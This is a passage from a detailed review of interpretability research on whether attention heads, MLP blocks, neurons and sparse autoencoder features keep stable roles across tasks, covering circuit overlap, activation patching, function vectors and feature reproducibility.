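Li and Subramani repeated their full analysis with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, while RelP computes the gradient with modified rules. They also ran the analysis on individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks.

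| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The searches kept selecting the same heads and MLP blocks for different examples of a task, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The selected neurons varied much more between examples, yet ablating a task's own neuron circuit did much more damage than ablating another task's. Indirect object identification (IOI) was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit didn't reduce its accuracy at all.

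The shared components do matter, since ablating the circuit of heads and blocks clearly did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of each on every task except Boolean logic. The specificity results hold with mean ablation as well as zero ablation. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for blocks.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components that belong to only one circuit. For this, they counted a component as part of a circuit only if it was selected in every example. Ablating the shared components did the most damage to every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But ablating those exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some circuits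 do contain components that are fairly specific to their task.

Circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. High overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect which components the method tends to select. EAP-IG favours MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models.

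The components shared across tasks are also mostly MLP blocks. The six EAP-IG circuits for Llama-3.2-3B have 17 components in common, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head attends mostly to a sink, the marker at the beginning of the text. The other two attend to words relevant to whichever task the model is given. Li and Subramani didn't study what the MLP blocks do.

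If a component matters for every task, its importance for one task is weak evidence that it performs an operation specific to that task. An early MLP block that prepares word encodings for later layers would matter for addition even if it did no arithmetic. Its role could still be stable across tasks, but that role would be preparing word encodings.

Even if ablating a component harms two tasks equally, the component may play a different role in each. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and it could use different ones for addition and for science questions. Ablating the whole block would then harm both tasks. The neuron results fit this possibility, since the neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks barely overlap.

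The specificity gap can also miss real differences. If ablating either of two circuits damages the model so badly that it fails the task, the gap will be close to zero even if one circuit contains components that only that task needs. This could plausibly happen when the ablations include many of the model's MLP blocks. Smaller interventions, such as patching one value from another prompt, would be less likely to hide such differences.

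Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including the study by Merullo and colleagues, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. This is a fair objection to the 78% overlap, but it has less force against the intervention on the inhibition heads. If those heads merely kept the model working, there would be no reason to expect pointing them at two particular colours to turn the mover heads away from those colours. The two studies also looked at different parts of the model. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while most of the components Li and Subramani found in every task are MLP blocks.

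### Common cores and recurring roles

Two more papers argue that models use the same components or roles across many tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studied *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, a model completing "The capital of China is" becomes more likely to say "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo". Earlier work had found attention heads whose removal reduces this effect, and concluded that these heads mostly differ from one relation to another.

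Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for such heads separately for each of 19 relations, including country and capital, object and colour, and part and whole. They selected 80 heads for each relation, and also 80 from a search on a mixture of relations. On average, the mixed set shared about 33 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

They also report that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set appear in at least one of the 19 other sets. However, 19 random selections of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads would be expected to include about 63 of the mixed set's 80, so the average overlap of 33 heads is better evidence for a common core.

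Zheng and Shi measured the effect of removing a set of heads by dividing the improvement in the model's preference for the right answer by the loss that the irrelevant sentence had caused. A score of 1 means full recovery. The mixed set scored 1.46 on average, and the sets found for each relation scored 1.40 on that relation. But a set found for one relation worked much better on that relation than on others, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that the model has a common core of heads, and other heads that matter more for particular relations.

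This result concerns the selection of heads and the effect of removing them, so it doesn't establish a common role. A score above 1 means that removing the heads did more than undo the harm from the irrelevant sentence, so the heads must also have affected the answer in another way. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that ablation doesn't fully show how the model decides between the right answer and the distracting one. One could test whether the heads carry the distracting word by replacing "Tokyo" with "Paris" in their input alone and checking whether they then promote "Paris", then repeating the test for several relations.

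In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) divide components into "functional" ones, which transform information, and "passthrough" ones, which mainly move it. They argue that both kinds recur in the circuits for IOI and for completing acronyms. In IOI, for example, they class name movers as functional and S-inhibition heads as passthrough.

Their method assigns these roles by comparing how similar the vectors at different positions are before and after the component acts. If $X$ is the component's input, $Y$ is its output, and $\operatorname{Sim}$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of positions, the score is

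$$\text{FI} = \frac{\|\operatorname{Sim}(X) - \operatorname{Sim}(Y)\|}{\|\operatorname{Sim}(X)\|}.$$

A high score counts as evidence for the functional role and a low score for the passthrough role. But an attention head can get a high score just by moving information. Suppose the first two words in a sentence have similar vectors and the third word's vector is different. If a head copies each vector unchanged to the next position, its outputs at the second and third positions will be similar instead. This changes the table of similarities even though the head hasn't transformed any of the vectors.

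The categories are also too broad to establish that a particular head keeps its role. Zheng and colleagues say they deliberately gave up detail about what a component does so that the categories would apply to any task. This may be useful for their main purpose of finding circuits automatically. But a head could copy names in one task and punctuation in another and be a passthrough component in both, so the label wouldn't help predict what the head will write.

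The evidence that models reuse a common core of components is stronger than the evidence that those components keep the same roles. Similar components appear across word frequencies, relations and tasks, which makes it unlikely that models build a separate set for each task. Far fewer studies have tested whether a component does the same thing each time, and the clearest positive results come from attention heads in GPT-2 models. The mover heads copy both names and colours, and the inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to both.

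The same studies also found that how the model uses a head can depend on the task. The inhibition heads direct the mover heads well in IOI sentences but not in questions about colours, and head 9.9 relies on different signals for the two name orders. In these cases, a head's operation changes less than the information that guides it. A researcher who knows that a head copies the word it attends to can reasonably guess what it will do in a new task, but still has to find out which word it will attend to and why.

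## Experiments that change the task and follow the same attention heads

If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Finding the same head in the circuits for both tasks doesn't test whether it carries that instruction. Another approach is to change a prompt's question but not its facts, and measure what the head does.

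### Moving an activation into a prompt with a different instruction

Experiments from 2026 used the first approach on instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Each group of prompts included competing operations, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" The researchers collected four kinds of evidence about the heads they selected.

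| Evidence | Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero-ablate the head and compare the damage across groups of prompts | The head matters more for one group than for the others |
| Decodability | Predict the kind of question from the head's activation | The activation contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its original activation at some positions in the same prompt | The model needs the head's output at those positions |
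| Cross-prompt transfer | Patch the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another | The activation carries the operation, if the answer changes to match and the controls rule out other explanations |

A head can pass the first three tests without carrying the operation. Suppose a head marks which words in a prompt are times. Removing it would make the model worse at clock questions, its activation would distinguish those questions from arithmetic, and restoring that activation would recover the lost performance. But copying its activation from an "after" question to a "before" question wouldn't make the model add instead of subtract.

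The transfer test needs controls because a patch can change an answer for many reasons. The *source* prompt supplies the activation, and the *target* prompt receives it.

- **Same prompt:** the target receives its own activation, which should change nothing.
- **Same operation:** both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in their wording or details. If the source's answer rises as much as in the main test, a change of operation can't explain the rise.
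- **Same answer:** the prompts ask for different operations that happen to give the same answer. A similar shift here suggests that the patch carries something about the answer or the prompt in general.
- **Random change:** the target receives a random change of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would do.

Clock times in Qwen show why these controls matter. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock questions and by at most 0.486 on any other group. Restoring the activation of the main head, 0.0, in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it only at the answer repaired 6%. The model therefore needs this head while it processes the question, where one would expect a signal for "add" or "subtract".

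Patching the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both questions used the same operation, the log-probability rose by 1.338, making the answer about 3.8 times as likely. Impossible answers also became more likely. The patch therefore seems to carry the source prompt's general context rather than the choice between adding and subtracting, which is plausible for a head in the first layer because it works directly on the encodings of the prompt's words.

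Other heads failed in a different way. Restoring Mistral's head 25.12 fully repaired the damage to date questions, but patching it from a prompt with the opposite operation changed the log-probability of that prompt's answer by only 0.001. Restoring Llama's head 8.11 repaired 95% of the damage to comparisons, but the same kind of patch lowered the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 0.21.

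Decodability also depends on what the classifier has to predict. A simple classifier recognised comparison questions 91% of the time using the activations of Mistral's selected comparison heads, but identified which comparison the question asked for only 4% of the time using the main head alone. Both could be called task information, but only information about which comparison to make could switch the model from the largest number to the smallest.

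The full transfer test with matched controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt group. No head tested this way passed all four tests. The researchers didn't test MLP blocks or larger combinations of heads this way.

The researchers ran two positive controls to check whether their method could detect a transferable operation. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to the residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the comparison, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, moving a residual state overrode the stated operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a random change. This worked in only one of three training runs, and the models from the other two hadn't formed a strong signal to move.

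Neither control shows that the method can detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model with a competing instruction. The failed transfers are therefore good evidence that these particular activations cannot switch the operation, but much weaker evidence that no activations elsewhere in the models can.

### Function vectors

Some task information does transfer between prompts. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models several examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. To find heads that carry the task, they patched each head's average activation from the correct examples into these shuffled prompts, a form of denoising.

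In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs on one task is its *function vector*:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads and $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. For "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

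A function vector doesn't contain the antonym of the new word, since Todd and colleagues calculated it without that word. It makes later components perform the task. The heads that supply it are therefore more like the switch in the two-head example than the carrier, and we can't conclude from the transfer that they compute antonyms.

The positive result for function vectors is consistent with the failed transfers of single heads. Todd and colleagues combined ten heads and averaged over many prompts, and the prompts that received the vector gave little or no competing evidence about the task. They also conveyed the task through examples, whereas the clock questions stated the operation in words. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as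 from examples, and found that only 4 to 7 of the top 20 heads were the same for both.

Researchers can override a competing task by replacing enough of the model's state. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model examples of one task, then replaced the whole residual state at the last position with one from a different task. When the examples called for the last item in a list, inserting a state from the "first item" task made the model give the first item 78% of the time. Across three such pairs of tasks, the model followed the inserted state in 77% to 95% of cases. However, a residual state contains the combined output of every earlier layer, so this doesn't identify which head supplied the task.

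Function vectors also encode the format of the prompt along with the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared vectors for the same relation taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. In Llama-3.1-70B, they added antonym vectors to a prompt ending in "salty". The vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with one.

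When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations between these formats, they found the same influential heads as before. So the same heads matter in each format, though the content of their activations changes. Transfer is more reliable when only the wording changes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight templates per task. For most tasks that a vector could steer at all, moving the vector between templates caused little loss.

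Nadaf also found that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model even though projecting the activations of an ordinary run onto the vocabulary didn't recover the right answer at any layer. A more flexible classifier recovered it in five of the ten. The projection tests for the answer rather than the task, so a vector that triggers a later computation could easily work before the answer is available. Failing to decode an answer from an activation therefore doesn't show that the activation has no causal role.

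### The same facts with a different question

A transfer between prompts usually moves many differences at once, which is why it needs so many controls. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, avoided some of this by giving a model the same three facts under two instructions. Each fact states whether a directed connection is present or absent. For example:

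- A → B is present.
- B → C is present.
- A → C is absent.

The *Compose path* question asks whether both steps of the path from A to C through B are present. They are, so the answer is true. The *Read direct edge* question asks whether A connects directly to C. It does not, so the answer is false. The model has the same information in both cases but has to use different parts of it.

Mohapatra and Bassett chose three attention heads in each model, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They measured two things at the last position of the prompt. *Influence* is how much a change at one site alters a later site. They shifted a head's output by two standard deviations in each direction along a fixed line, which they had estimated from the difference between the two instructions. If $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the resulting values at site $j$, in standard deviations,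 the influence of head $i$ is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{4}.$$

*Importance* is how much the site matters for the answer. They replaced its whole activation with an average and measured the fall in the margin between the right and wrong answers:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}.$$

Importance is an ordinary ablation effect, while influence measures how one component affects another. Everything between the two components still runs, so influence also includes effects that pass through other components. Like an effect with a nonzero INT, influence depends on the state of the rest of the model.

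In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1, H1's weak negative influence on H2 almost disappeared, going from −0.0145 for the path question to a slightly positive 0.00101 for the direct question. H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on the later point in the stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

Mohapatra and Bassett then compared whole patterns by treating a model's six influence values for each question as a vector and calculating the angle between the two vectors. They did the same with the four importance values. In all four models where they made this comparison, the angle was larger for influence than for importance. This might mean that a component's connections change with the task more than its importance does.

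That conclusion depends heavily on the point in the residual stream, which accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of every importance vector. Changes in the heads' importance therefore barely affect the angle between vectors. For example, if the importance values change from (0.2, 0, 0, 8) to (0, 0.2, 0, 8), the first head loses all its importance to the second, but the angle is only about 2°, compared with 90° if the last value, for the residual stream point, is left out.

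| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

When the comparison included only heads, the influence pattern turned further than the importance pattern in two models and less far in the other two, and none of the four differences was statistically reliable. Influence does change with the question, but the evidence doesn't establish that it generally changes more than the heads' importance. The angle also doesn't reflect changes in overall size. In Gemma, the importance of the point in the stream fell from 8.04 to 3.31 logits between the questions, while the importance pattern turned by only about 4°.

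### Switching the question inside the model

Changing a written question also changes the words that the heads process. To avoid this, Mohapatra and Bassett edited the model's activations instead of the text. They used two simpler questions, one about whether the connection in Fact 1 is present and one about Fact 2. They averaged the difference between the model's activations under the two questions over examples where both have the same answer. They then added this average difference before layer 12, from the position that specifies the fact to the end of the prompt.

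In both Gemma and Qwen, the edit switched the model to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differ, and left the answer unchanged on all 512 prompts where they agree. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

The experiment tests which fact a head responds to by changing one fact at a time and measuring the squared change in the head's output. The table gives these values before and after the edit. The written question asks about Fact 1 in both cases.

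| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 | Response to Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

After the edit, the heads switch almost completely from Fact 1 to Fact 2. Fact 2's share of each head's total response rose by 78.9 percentage points at Gemma's H2 and 97.1 at its H3. In Qwen, it rose by 68.7 and 91.8 points, respectively. Each head responds to Fact 2 about as strongly as it responded to Fact 1 before the edit.

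Mohapatra and Bassett measured all 672 attention heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen, and found that the typical head after the edited layer shifted towards the other fact, so this shift isn't specific to H2 and H3. Once earlier components have selected a fact, many later heads may respond to it just because it is now in the residual stream.

Each of the two heads also does little on its own to produce the new answer. Restoring either one to its output from before the edit reversed between 0.6% and 1.6% of the change in the answer's margin. The heads are still useful places to observe the switch.

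### Predicting one head's response from another's

The edit might also change how H3 responds to H2. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with *response maps*, which predict a change in H3's output from a change in H2's. They shifted H2 up and down along two directions, one for each fact. Let $\mathbf{p}_k$ be the difference this makes at H2 for direction $k$, and $\mathbf{q}_k$ the resulting difference at H3. Each direction gives a matrix $M_k$ that turns $\mathbf{p}_k$ into $\mathbf{q}_k$, and the response map $M$ is the average of the two:

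$$M_k = \frac{\mathbf{q}_k\mathbf{p}_k^\top}{\mathbf{p}_k^\top\mathbf{p}_k}, \qquad M = \frac{M_1 + M_2}{2}.$$

For every prompt, they calculated one map before the edit and one after it. In a separate test, they replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed by one fact, and used the maps to predict the effect on H3. If the edit leaves the relationship between H2 and H3 unchanged, the map for the current condition should predict that effect no better than the average of the two maps.

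| Prediction | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| H3 doesn't change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

The map for the current condition reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Compared with predicting no change (first row), the same map removed about 82% of the error in Gemma and 19% in Qwen. Neither map captures much of how H3 responds to H2 in Qwen, which helps explain why knowing the task adds little there. In both models, the improvement came mainly from the two facts that the questions are about.

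The maps' predictions have also not been shown to carry over to new prompts. Each map comes from interventions on the same prompt it is used to predict, and it needs the measured change at H2 as an input. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest testing maps on new graphs and instructions without measuring them again. Until someone does, the result supports only a claim about the two heads' relationship on a given prompt.

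Another experiment changed the surrounding facts instead of the question. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two connections were both present. They made the same change to H2's output whether the second connection was present or absent. When it was present, the first connection could decide the answer, and H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. Since the change at H2 was identical, the difference must come from how the rest of the model passed it on. After adjusting for random changes, however, the effect in Gemma appeared for only one of the two connections.

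All these tasks use short lists of connections between invented names, with true-or-false answers. This makes it easy to know which fact matters, but ordinary text rarely separates the facts from the question so cleanly. Mohapatra and Bassett also followed only three heads in each model, mostly chosen for their contribution to the answer. Gemma and Qwen differed so much that a third model may not behave like either.

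### A changed operation or changed inputs

Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that task context changes the roles of shared components. Their results show that it changes which facts the heads respond to and how later components respond to the heads, but each head may still perform the same operation. H3, for example, might always pass on whichever fact earlier components have selected, in which case the edit changes only its input. The nearly equal response to the two facts fits this explanation well.

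The response maps don't rule out the possibility that only the component's input changed either. Suppose a component always squares its input. Increasing the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.2 when the input is 1, and by about 0.6 when it is 3. Maps measured at these two inputs would have slopes of 2 and 6, and each would predict better in its own case than a map with their average slope of 4, even though the operation is the same. We should therefore expect the map for the current task to predict better whether the operation changed or only its input did.

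In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found heads in Pythia models that support the right answer and heads that suppress it on tasks where the model infers a rule from labelled pairs of digits. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on one such task supported it when the task was to give antonyms. Wang describes this as a change of role, but "supports" and "suppresses" describe an effect on the answer, which can change while the operation stays the same. For example, copy suppression by head 10.7 in GPT-2 small helps on some prompts and harms on others.

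To separate the operation from its input, a researcher has to change the parts of a head's input one at a time. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did this with questions such as "find the fruit" placed after a list of objects. Their hypothesis was that certain heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model use the query for what to look for and the keys for what each item is. They tested it in two steps:

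1. They took the heads' queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit and patched them into a prompt that asks for a vehicle in a different list. The model then preferred the fruit in the *new* list in 86% of cases.
2. They kept those queries and also exchanged the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then preferred the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

We would expect both results if the heads choose the item whose key matches the query. Changing the task changes the query and changing the list changes the keys, but the heads match them in the same way. Copying the source's answer couldn't explain the first result, because the source list didn't contain the fruit that the model chose.

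Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching a single one of these heads was often too weak to change the answer, because other heads counteracted it. They patched 79 heads together. The transfer tests in Qwen, Llama and Mistral moved the outputs of at most a few selected heads, not their queries. A head's output carries what it has already extracted from the source prompt, while its query can specify what to extract from the new one. Those tests could easily miss an operation stored in many heads' queries.

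The filter description also holds only in some cases. Using the heads they had found with object categories, Sen Sharma and colleagues got a success rate of 84% for professions but only 4% for rhymes. The success rate fell almost to zero when the question came before the list. With that order, the model can mark whether each item matches as it reads the list, then use the marks to choose an item. The researchers confirmed this by moving the marks to another item, which the model then chose. Changing the order of the prompt can therefore change which mechanism produces the answer, even when the task and items stay the same.

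A similar experiment could settle the question for H3 in Gemma. The researcher would patch only H3's query from a "Fact 2" prompt into a "Fact 1" prompt with the same facts, and separately patch its keys and values. If patching the query alone makes H3 respond to Fact 2, it retrieves whichever fact the query selects. If patching the keys and values has that effect, earlier components have already changed the information H3 receives. In either case, the researcher should use the description of H3 to predict its output on new graphs before measuring it. If one description predicts the output under both questions, only H3's input has changed.

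Testing how later components use H3's output also requires inserting the same change in that output under both questions. The experiment with two connections did this for H2 with different facts, but not with different questions. If the same change affects later components differently under the two questions, a description of H3's output may still hold for both, but a description of its full computational role has to include the question.

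## Whether a different unit would be more stable

A researcher who can't find one description of a head that holds in every context may be describing the wrong unit. The head may contain smaller units that each do one thing, or it may be part of a larger one. The transformer's designers chose to divide attention into heads, and nothing in training forces each head to have a single function.

### Criteria for choosing a unit

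In the 2026 version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues give four criteria for a good mediator:

- **Sparsity:** it uses as little of the network as possible.
- **Generality:** it explains the behaviour on as wide a range of inputs as possible.
- **Selectivity:** it explains the behaviour of interest and little else.
- **Faithfulness:** it stays true to what the original model does.

People also have to be able to understand the unit if the goal is to explain a behaviour. This matters less for testing an existing hypothesis, which mainly means checking whether patches change the output as predicted. It also matters less for editing a model, where the edit has to work without side effects.

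The criteria for choosing a unit often conflict. All the information in a model passes through each layer, so patching a whole layer has the same effect as changing the prompt. A layer is therefore very general but not selective. Smaller units are usually more selective, but there are more of them to search, and researchers often need a separate training procedure to find them.

| Unit | How researchers obtain it | Main strength | Main weakness |
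|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or MLP block | From the architecture | Few to search | Contains too much to interpret |
| Neuron or attention head | From the architecture | Researchers can test them one by one | Often has several functions |
| Subspace | By a trained search for a proposed variable | Can isolate a variable spread over many neurons | The search may learn something the model doesn't use |
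| Single direction | Often by training without a hypothesis | Usually easier to interpret | Depends on the training procedure |

Stability isn't one of the four criteria. Generality comes closest, but a unit can matter on many inputs while doing something different on each.

### Neurons and directions

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, even though its activation is just one number. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts. Grouping neurons doesn't fully solve this, because a direction can give each neuron a different weight.

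Individual neurons may also recur too rarely to describe a task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the selected neurons varied widely between examples.

A search for a direction can find a misleading pathway, as the IOI patches showed. Whether a direction seems stable can also depend on its label. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model trained to play Othello. Researchers first assumed that it represented which pieces were black and which were white. Later work found that it represents which pieces are "mine" and which are "my opponent's", and the colour that counts as "mine" switches every turn. If the direction for "mine" were labelled "black", its meaning would seem to change after each move.

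### Singular directions inside a head

Researchers can also divide a head using its own weights. *Singular value decomposition* splits $W_{QK}$, the matrix that determines where the head attends, into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each part checks for one direction at the current position and another at a position the head might attend to. The *singular value* $\sigma_k$ weights that check. If each check detects a different thing, it could be a unit with one function.

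In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 small. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every singular direction, using as few directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions similar. On IOI, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the original model's answer 77% of the time. On the greater-than task, about 5% of the directions matched it only 33% of the time. The 33% is harder to interpret because many years are valid answers, and the predicted probabilities stayed about as close to the original as on IOI.

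They then examined three directions in head 9.6, one of the name movers:

- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Its average value is 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- Direction 28 responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one sentence, its value falls from 5.22 at the first "Kevin" to 2.07 at the second.
- Direction 1 responds very strongly to the first token of the text and hardly at all to the others.

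Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but the three directions could be parts of one operation. A head that copies names has to distinguish names from other words, and heads often attend to the first token when they have little to contribute. The descriptions of directions 7 and 28 also come from IOI sentences, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of text. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

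Another difficulty is that a head's singular directions are always perpendicular, even when its functions are not. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when singular directions match features. They trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and a head that should attend when one particular feature was at the current position and another at the earlier one. The head developed one large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. They proved that, under their assumptions, the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

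The match also held for 20 pairs of features when each pair had a different strength. The difference matters because the decomposition can mix two directions in any proportion if their singular values are equal. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a few singular directions account for much of a head's attention score, as the theory predicts. This supports using them as candidate units, but each still needs a test of its function.

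In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) split a head's output into the part predicted from the head's average attention between pairs of tokens and the remainder, which they treat as context-specific. This helps to find heads that depend on context, but the context-specific part could still combine several functions.

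### Features from sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues used to study heads are small networks. They encode an activation $h$ as a long list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstruct it:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a trigger, meaning the inputs that activate it, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A *transcoder* is similar but predicts a component's output from its input. The hope is that each feature will represent one thing, because so few are active at once.

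A feature's label can misdescribe what activates it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It activates after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Another feature activates on "coffee" and related words in any context.

A feature that activates consistently may still have little effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested ten features for particular names, and all ten activated on every paraphrase of the IOI prompts. Features more specific to one name tended to have less effect when ablated (correlation −0.56), but ten features are too few to establish a general pattern.

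Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether the same feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed features from Gemma-2-2B one at a time and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. If $v_i$ is the direction of this change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the agreement across $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

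A value of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction.

They first selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. On one task, removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. But a feature had one consistent direction of effect in only three of 239 cases.

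This doesn't show that the features' roles changed. As Hoang and colleagues point out, a feature that helps copy a word should affect the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The description "raises the logit of the word to be copied" could hold in both prompts, but comparing directions, as the test does, doesn't establish whether it does.

The results for features linked to a city's country are stronger evidence against a stable effect, since one might expect a feature for France to change similar logits each time. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that varied along a few directions. Another 8,750 features, 45% of those selected, had usable effects in too few contexts to judge.

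### Learning the features again

A model's heads and neurons stay the same when a researcher repeats an analysis, but its sparse autoencoder features may change if the autoencoder is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30% of them were shared. Stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

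A feature found in only one run could still have a stable effect across prompts. But if another run divides the same activations differently, the first set of features can't simply be the model's own units.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and these contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. A smaller group reappeared in almost no other run, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together, however, these unstable features covered much the same subspace each time, so for them the subspace is more reproducible than any single direction in it.

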